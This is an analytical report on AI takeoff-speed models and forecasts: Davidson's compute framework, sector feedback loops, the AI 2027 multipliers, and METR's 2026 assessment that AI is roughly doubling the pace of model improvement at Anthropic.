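Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the first full model of these loops. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their 2020 economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would pay for itself and organisations could do it within a year if they tried.

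Davidson first guessed that, with 2020 algorithms, developers would need about 10^32 operations to train AI for the first milestone and 10^36 for the second, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The evidence for this gap was weak. The difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested about five orders of magnitude, while the relationship between brain size and intelligence suggested about two. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

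He then estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. The effective compute in the largest training run is

software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × dollars spent

If human effort and investment alone drove all three, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. A more careful simulation with additional bottlenecks gave twelve years.

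AI shortens this by doing part of the research and part of the work in the rest of the economy. Suppose that it takes over half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but this helps less and less as the human half becomes the bottleneck. In Davidson's best guess, the limits are:

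smallest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share automated)^3

Automating 20 per cent of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64. The same formulas apply to research, so progress speeds up long before AI can do everything. Including this effect reduced the twelve years to about five.

Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs. The median was about three years, and 80 per cent of the results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Feedback only partly explains the shortest times. If the gap is small and the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips, developers can cross most of the gap by using a larger share. He expected AI to get far beyond human level less than a year after full automation.

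Several of his assumptions now look too cautious. He assumed that software efficiency would double every two and a half years at first, and that world spending on AI chips would double every three years. By most estimates, software efficiency and the stock of AI chips have each at least tripled every year since then. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, and at that rate developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years. However, the size of the gap is as uncertain as it was in 2023, and the model leaves out data and most of the delays in training and deploying AI.

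It also includes a limit on how far human or AI labour can replace machines and equipment, which matters more for the wider loops than for software. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. On those figures, AI could produce chip designs much faster than the economy could expand to manufacture them.

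### Loops that strengthen one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general successor to this model. It treats the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one sector can make research in others more productive. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips allow more software experiments. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector.

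A network can accelerate even if none of its sectors could do so alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6 per cent. This is below 1, so software progress would fade if hardware stood still. Suppose hardware has the same weak feedback, and a 1 per cent improvement in either also speeds up progress in the other by 0.5 per cent. When both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates.

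For two sectors that would each fade alone, the general condition is

effect of software on hardware × effect of hardware on software > (1 − software's own feedback) × (1 − hardware's own feedback)

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the condition holds. If each sector raised the other's speed by only 0.3 per cent, the left side would be 0.09 and growth would fade. Growth would also fade if either link were missing, for example if better chips helped software research but AI could not help to design chips, because the left side would then be zero.

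In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth reaches the threshold for becoming explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 per cent, long-run growth would double. Investment already adds machines, buildings and ideas, but not workers. When AI does some of the work, investment can buy labour too, and each dollar spent on running AI may eventually return more than a dollar of output. Automating one more task in hardware research moves the economy several times as far towards the threshold as automating one more in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished so little.

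In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere, and output reaches infinity within six years. Infinite output is impossible, but the result shows that, in this model, fully automating software research can lead to explosive growth with little automation elsewhere.

These results depend heavily on how well AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. The 13 per cent threshold comes from a formula in which it can always do so to some extent. If AI did 13 per cent of all work and the number of AI workers grew a thousandfold, output would rise by a factor of 1,000^0.13, or about 2.5, and another thousandfold increase would raise it by the same factor again. With the bottlenecks in Davidson's 2023 framework, even unlimited AI labour on 13 per cent of tasks would raise output only about 1.5-fold, and the feedback would soon fade.

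Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, before the tasks left to humans limit it. The outcome depends on how fast the share of automated tasks rises, which the growth model can't predict by itself. An economy just past the threshold could also take many decades to reach very high growth. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a condition for eventual acceleration, and is little help in judging whether years of progress would fit into months.

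### When economic feedback tips the balance

Cunningham and colleagues give a similar condition for a single AI company or for the whole economy. It adds the loop through software to two economic loops, and growth accelerates if

software loop + training-compute and data loop + research-compute loop > 1

In the second loop, more capable AI brings in money that pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable. In the third, the money pays for experiments and automated researchers, who improve the algorithms. They have no values for the economic loops, so the following numbers are purely illustrative:

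| Effect of a 1% increase in... | on... | is... |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability | 0.5% |
| Capability | Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.4% |
| Capability | Money for compute | 0.4% |
| Training compute | Capability | 0.5% |
| Research compute | Speed of algorithmic progress | 1% |

The strength of each loop is the product of the strengths of its links. For simplicity, we assume that the company buys no extra data, that its compute eventually grows in proportion to its budget, and that earlier algorithmic gains make later ones neither easier nor harder.

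1. The software loop is 0.5 × 1.4, or 0.7. On a fixed stock of chips, progress fades.
2. The training-compute loop is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.
3. The research-compute loop is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.2.
4. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates.

Both economic loops depend on how much more money better models bring in. With the other numbers unchanged, the total passes 1 only if a 1 per cent gain in capability brings in more than 0.3 per cent more money. If it brings in only 0.2 per cent more, the total is 0.9 and progress fades, however good the company's researchers are at using additional chips.

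Crossing the threshold in this way would not remove the delays. If new chips arrive two years after the revenue that pays for them, the economic loops can't compress several years of progress into the first few months. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their main estimate partly for this reason. An individual company can get chips faster by outbidding others for ones that already exist. But a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute could increase its share at most tenfold, and others would have less compute as a result.

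### Evidence that the loops are operating

Parts of every loop already exist. AI has optimised circuits for production chips, according to research that Genewein and colleagues cite. This shows that AI can contribute to chip design, but not how much faster chips improve as a result.

The link between capability and money is clearer inside AI companies than in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and faster at Anthropic. But most of their spending still comes from investors, who are paying for what they expect AI to do. This funding can make the feedback loop run faster than revenue alone would support, but the loop can also stop if investors change their minds. Revenue growth also partly reflects customers adopting abilities that models already had. People seem to value chatbots at considerably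 more than the companies earn from them, so better AI could raise welfare a great deal without financing many chips.

In the wider economy, money has mostly flowed towards AI so far. US investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026), and AI-related spending accounted for a large share of economic growth. This spending goes into building AI, but the feedback loop also requires AI to raise the output of the firms that use it. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These effects are small, so the loop through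 the whole economy is still very weak.

Construction times and shortages of memory chips and power slow the loops further. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and they have cancelled $85 billion worth in three years. The largest cloud companies are investing far more than that in 2026 alone, so opposition has delayed individual sites more than it has limited total investment. It could matter more if it spreads, because a company that loses a site also loses the revenue that would have paid for the next one.

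Basil Halperin, a co-author of both 2026 papers, raises the more basic problem that AI investment could "run out of GDP". If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world's annual output when Davidson wrote his framework. Investment growth would have to slow long before then unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI will add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years with predictions of growth above 30 per cent a year, which would make the world economy about 14 times larger in the same period. In their own model, GATE, rapid growth occurs more easily than they had expected, and much larger investment than today's is justified.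 But a model can show only that the investment would pay off if AI automates enough work, and investors have to provide the money before they know whether it will.

How much the economic loops can contribute therefore depends on when human-level AI arrives. If AI can do most intellectual work by about 2030, the extra output could begin to pay for chips while investment is still growing quickly. If it takes ten years longer, investment growth will probably have already slowed to the pace of the ordinary economy, and AI will have to reach human level while compute grows much more slowly.

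## How large and how long a speed-up could be

If fully automating AI research accelerates software progress, the size of the speed-up depends on how much the pace jumps at first, how the returns to research effort, *r*, then change, and how much software can improve before it reaches the limits of the chips it runs on. If the pace jumps eightfold and stays there, a company makes eight years' worth of software progress in one year. If *r* is below 1, the pace slows after the jump, and the company makes less progress that year. Even if *r* starts above 1, it eventually drops below 1 because improvements get scarcer as software approaches its limit.

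### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden combined these quantities in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold while the company's chips stay the same. Each run of the simulation draws four inputs at random:

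| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| *r* at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible efficiency gain before the limit | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 |
| *p*, the gain in speed from extra researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With *p* at 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. Before automation, software doubles every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as having twice as many automated researchers. An eightfold jump shortens this to about 11 days. From then on,

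next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

At the middle values the exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the first. Davidson and Houlden also assume that every doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and if it starts at 2.4, it stays above 1 for more than half the distance.

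In about 60 per cent of runs, software alone produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it produces at least ten. The chances of making the same gains within four months are about 40 and 10 per cent, respectively. A year of AI progress means the recent yearly gain from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that gain to software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from the reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think that making thirty years of progress in one year would take a radically new approach to AI.

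### What drives the result

Over a full year, the initial jump in the speed of software progress matters most. To make three years of AI progress in one, software has to advance six times as fast as before on average. The simulation draws the jump evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, so it exceeds 6 in 60 per cent of runs. Ten years of progress in one requires a factor of 20, which the jump exceeds in 17 per cent of runs. These figures ignore *r* and the limit, but they almost match the simulation's results because runs that accelerate happen to make up for runs that fade. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Three years of progress in four months requires a factor of 18, which the jump alone provides in only 21 per cent of runs, about half the share that reach it in the simulation.

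The range for the jump is based mostly on judgement. When five AI researchers imagined this 900-fold workforce, their direct answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, but their answers about separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times. A simple growth model gives 15 times. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because they get in one another's way, while thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of 8, lower than all three estimates, because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

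Their value for *r* starts from data, but most of the steps after that are estimates:

| Step | *r* after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Past progress in computer vision | 1.4 | Measured trends |
| Better software also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
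| No new algorithms suited to larger hardware | 1.7 | A second set of efficiency measurements |
| Software is nearer its limit by 2030 | 1.2 | Depends on the guess about the limit |

The final value is close to the first only because large corrections nearly cancel. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps give an *r* of about 0.6, and progress slows from the start. If the correct factor were four instead of two, *r* would be about 2.4.

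Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. In one, training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, which uses up some of the software gains but barely changes the results. In the other, the speed-up builds gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent in this version, probably because they also raised *r* and moved the limit further away.

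### How much better software could get

Nobody has measured the limit of software efficiency, so Davidson and Houlden estimate it by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first AI able to automate research will take about 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime learning. This leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Allowing for uncertainty, they use a range of 100-fold to a million-fold.

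They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. Under scaling laws for language models, a network of that size should be trained on far more data, which could imply an efficiency gain of up to 100,000-fold. Other possible gains come from studying only relevant material, from better teaching, and from learning algorithms that don't have to run in a biological brain. Multiplying their low guesses gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10^14. They cut the upper figure to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap.

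This is weak evidence for such large numbers. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude, while even the lowest value in the simulation is six. Other researchers assume much lower limits. By default, the economic model GATE lets software become at most 10,000 times more efficient than today's, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion would last for more than a tenfold gain. If Erdil and Barnett are right, such an explosion could not produce even three years of AI progress, which on Davidson and Houlden's scale is a 1,000-fold gain. A low limit would matter much more than the simulation suggests, because the simulation's range does not include low limits.

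### AI 2027's four steps

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI takes over coding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the timing by estimating how long human researchers would need for each step without AI's help or extra training compute, then dividing by a multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

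| Milestone | Multiplier | Years people would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The superhuman researcher matches the best human researcher but works 30 times as fast and has many copies. The superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that human is above the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans in every kind of intellectual work.

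The multiplier rises during each step. Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at a multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. If the multiplier grew smoothly from 25 to 250, the research would take about three and a half months.

The first multiplier, 5, comes from guesses about how abundant coding labour would help. For example, a company could concentrate its chips on its best project, or stop failed experiments sooner. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this method to the superhuman researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They preferred this calculation:

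1. Thinking 30 times as fast makes research about 7 times as fast, because each researcher has less compute per hour of thought.
2. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3.
3. Making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
4. The loss of variety among near-identical copies cuts the total roughly in half, to 26.

Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on informal polls for the compute penalty in the first step, and adjusted the results by judgement. The third step relies on answers from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They guessed that a company of researchers with the best judgement about experiments would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with median judgement. Squaring that gives about 10, which turns the multiplier of 25 into 250. The last multiplier, 2,000, is a further extrapolation.

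The human-only times are just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to the next milestone. They assumed that the field would have done ten years' worth of research by the time AI matched a median researcher, and that people would need five more years to reach a superhuman one. If people needed ten more years, the next milestone would take another 60. Their 80 per cent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

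These assumptions imply an *r* of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that doubling *r* to account for new abilities is not enough, because a better method may achieve things that no amount of extra work with an older one could. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. A simple count of researchers can therefore miss the effect of better methods, but the argument gives no estimate of how large that effect is. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

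### How the forecast changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this calculation with a model based on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With all other inputs held fixed, progress accelerates only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before in AI 2027's calculation, but takes 1.2 times as long in the new model's median case. If the first doubling takes four months, the next three take 2.8, 2.0 and 1.4 months under the old assumption, but 4.8, 5.8 and 6.9 months under the new one. The change came mainly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills.

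The new model still gave a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median. Lifland put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year at 30 per cent, and in under three years at 60 per cent, compared with the model's 26 and 43 per cent. His figures were higher partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production. In a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026), he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. He said that how fast AI improves at research taste was the most important number in the model, and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly.

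For a time, progress was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The November 2026 update reversed much of this. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by then. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. But they could not firmly explain why the model had failed. Fitting the model to one surprising observation corrects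 its starting point but does not reduce the uncertainty about feedback after full automation.

Others also changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon, and that Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many sceptics remain.

### What experts and forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study (METR, 2025) in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. This would mean that effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that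 improvements after pretraining were the most likely source of such an acceleration, and that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much.

These answers are consistent with the 60 per cent from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which assumes full automation and sets no deadline. Someone who accepted that figure but put the chance of full automation by the deadline at only one in three would also arrive at about 20 per cent.

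The participants then gave estimates on the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The two groups' medians moved to 20.5 and 18 per cent, so most of the disagreement disappeared. But the groups still disagreed about how an acceleration would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent and the experts' was above 18 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The medians are only suggestive, because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

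Field and colleagues' interviews from about the same time explain more of the reasoning. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether the gains would feed back on themselves, and whether participants expected an intelligence explosion. They did not ask for a multiplier, so the study can't show how large a speed-up the participants expected.

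Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then takes over more and more research. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Company researchers said their employers encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, while some academics feared that raising it would hurt their reputations.

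### Why agreement on dates is not enough

Forecasts of when AI reaches human level depend mainly on how quickly it is improving now. There is much less evidence about what happens afterwards, which determines the size of the speed-up. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, superforecasters gave a median date of 2028 for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, two years earlier than the experts did. Yet in METR's pilot, which used a different group of experts, superforecasters thought a rapid acceleration less than half as likely as the experts did.

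Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year. People who agree on the 2028 date could still give very different answers. Some expect AI to improve itself far beyond human ability within months and soon produce technology that would have taken people centuries. Others think the feedback has to pass through factories and robots, so the transformation would take years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, or think AI will merely stop it from slowing down.

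Differing definitions of AGI also make estimates of takeoff length hard to compare. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, which makes their takeoff look longer. If one forecaster measures from when AI automates coding and another from when it can do every intellectual job, they will give different lengths for the same sequence of events.

If human-level AI arrives early, the takeoff also won't necessarily be fast. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur together, because the same assumptions make automation more powerful before and after the milestone. Kokotajlo suspects the opposite could be true, because if human-level AI comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and the first system to reach that level could improve extremely quickly.

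## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers examine its internal records. AI now does a large share of the work at Anthropic, and the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but this feedback loop still seems too weak to sustain itself. That conclusion relies partly on employees' guesses about their own productivity.

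### How much of the work AI does

The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. This measure counts a routine test the same as a change that makes training cheaper. It also leaves out the time engineers spend deciding what to build and checking the result.

The amount of code per person has risen too. Anthropic reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the rise still implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. For example, if doubling the amount of code, with everything else unchanged, multiplies a researcher's output by 2^(1/3), then eight times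 as much code multiplies it by 8^(1/3), or 2. The argument assumes that each line is as useful as before. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the amount of useful code has only quadrupled, which multiplies output by about 1.6. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Anthropic also estimates how much R&D work AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This comes closer to measuring research, but Anthropic's own models produce the ratings, so any bias in them affects the result. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The measure also leaves out how much AI speeds up work that people still lead.

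Internal tests show rapid improvement on particular research tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another test measures how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's real training runs did not become 52 times cheaper, probably because engineers had already removed most of the waste from the code that runs them.

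OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI in more general terms. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that employees use AI "in practically all parts of the company", including for training and evaluating future models. Google says that AI helps, to varying degrees, with almost all coding, technical design and research ideas. These statements show that AI is widely used, but a company could say the same whether its research was going 10 per cent faster or ten times faster. The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models is more specific, but it measures how much AI labour the company uses rather than what that labour achieves.

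### What employees report and what trials find

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask people how much more they achieve with AI. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan cites figures from November 2025, when the heaviest AI users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

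Outside estimates have been lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of 2026.

| Source of estimate | Period | What it covers | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's heavy users | November 2025 | Their own productivity | Median 2×, mean over 3× |
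| METR's survey | March 2026 | Value of respondents' own work | 2× |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Early 2026 | Engineering speed, judged from outside | 1.6× |
| Anthropic's employees | Spring 2026 | Their own productivity with Mythos Preview | 4× |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | Speed at their own work | 12× |

People can mean different things by these numbers. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts instead of one has worked faster, but the other nine charts may not be worth much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding interpretation of the fourfold figure, in which AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work every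 hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely.

A controlled trial gives a further reason for doubt. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, although the programmers had tended to think that AI was helping them. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent figure no longer applies, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

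A later trial found some evidence of a speed-up, and METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI by early 2026. But METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took. METR therefore regards the trial as very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

Anthropic also cited a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6's abilities in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but because of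 other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measures how quickly the models improve rather than how productive employees feel. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

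The team mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5–2.8× |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9× |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4× |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would be no surprise |

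The 95 per cent interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in each model's score. To build the index, researchers also have to assume how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption, and most of the assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Two things could explain why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when the data include every developer. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is the better guide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may also have become too specialised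 in the kinds of task the benchmarks contain. The newest models also score so highly on many benchmarks that further gains are hard to measure.

Data on unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding more internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made this explanation much less plausible. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it. It saw only records of these models and did not ask to test them.

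Most of the team agreed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They relied partly on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that best informed METR's conclusions, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers could interpret much of the redacted evidence in several ways.

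### What caused the acceleration

The team were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Steady growth in compute was already part of the old pace, so it can't explain a change. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year and contributing half of all progress, with better algorithms contributing the other half. For compute alone to double the overall pace, it would have had to grow 64-fold (4^3) a year.

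This rules out only one kind of compute as the main cause. Extra chips for experiments could also have helped. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between safety work and making models more capable, so the public assessment can't show whether a change in that split contributed.

The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told the team that AI had made it practical to try many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "it's hard to say exactly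 how much" AI was speeding up their work.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with a change OpenAI had made earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning.

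Reinforcement learning could have had an effect of this size. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that on three of its four measures of AI ability, the trend was two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The catch-up theory would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI's acceleration came before October 2025. The theory is consistent with the finding that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, but it casts doubt on the 80 per cent figure. METR's reasons for that figure are redacted, so outsiders can't choose between the two explanations with much confidence.

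AI contributed mainly by helping human researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers saw early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been one of the most useful parts for judging what happens next.

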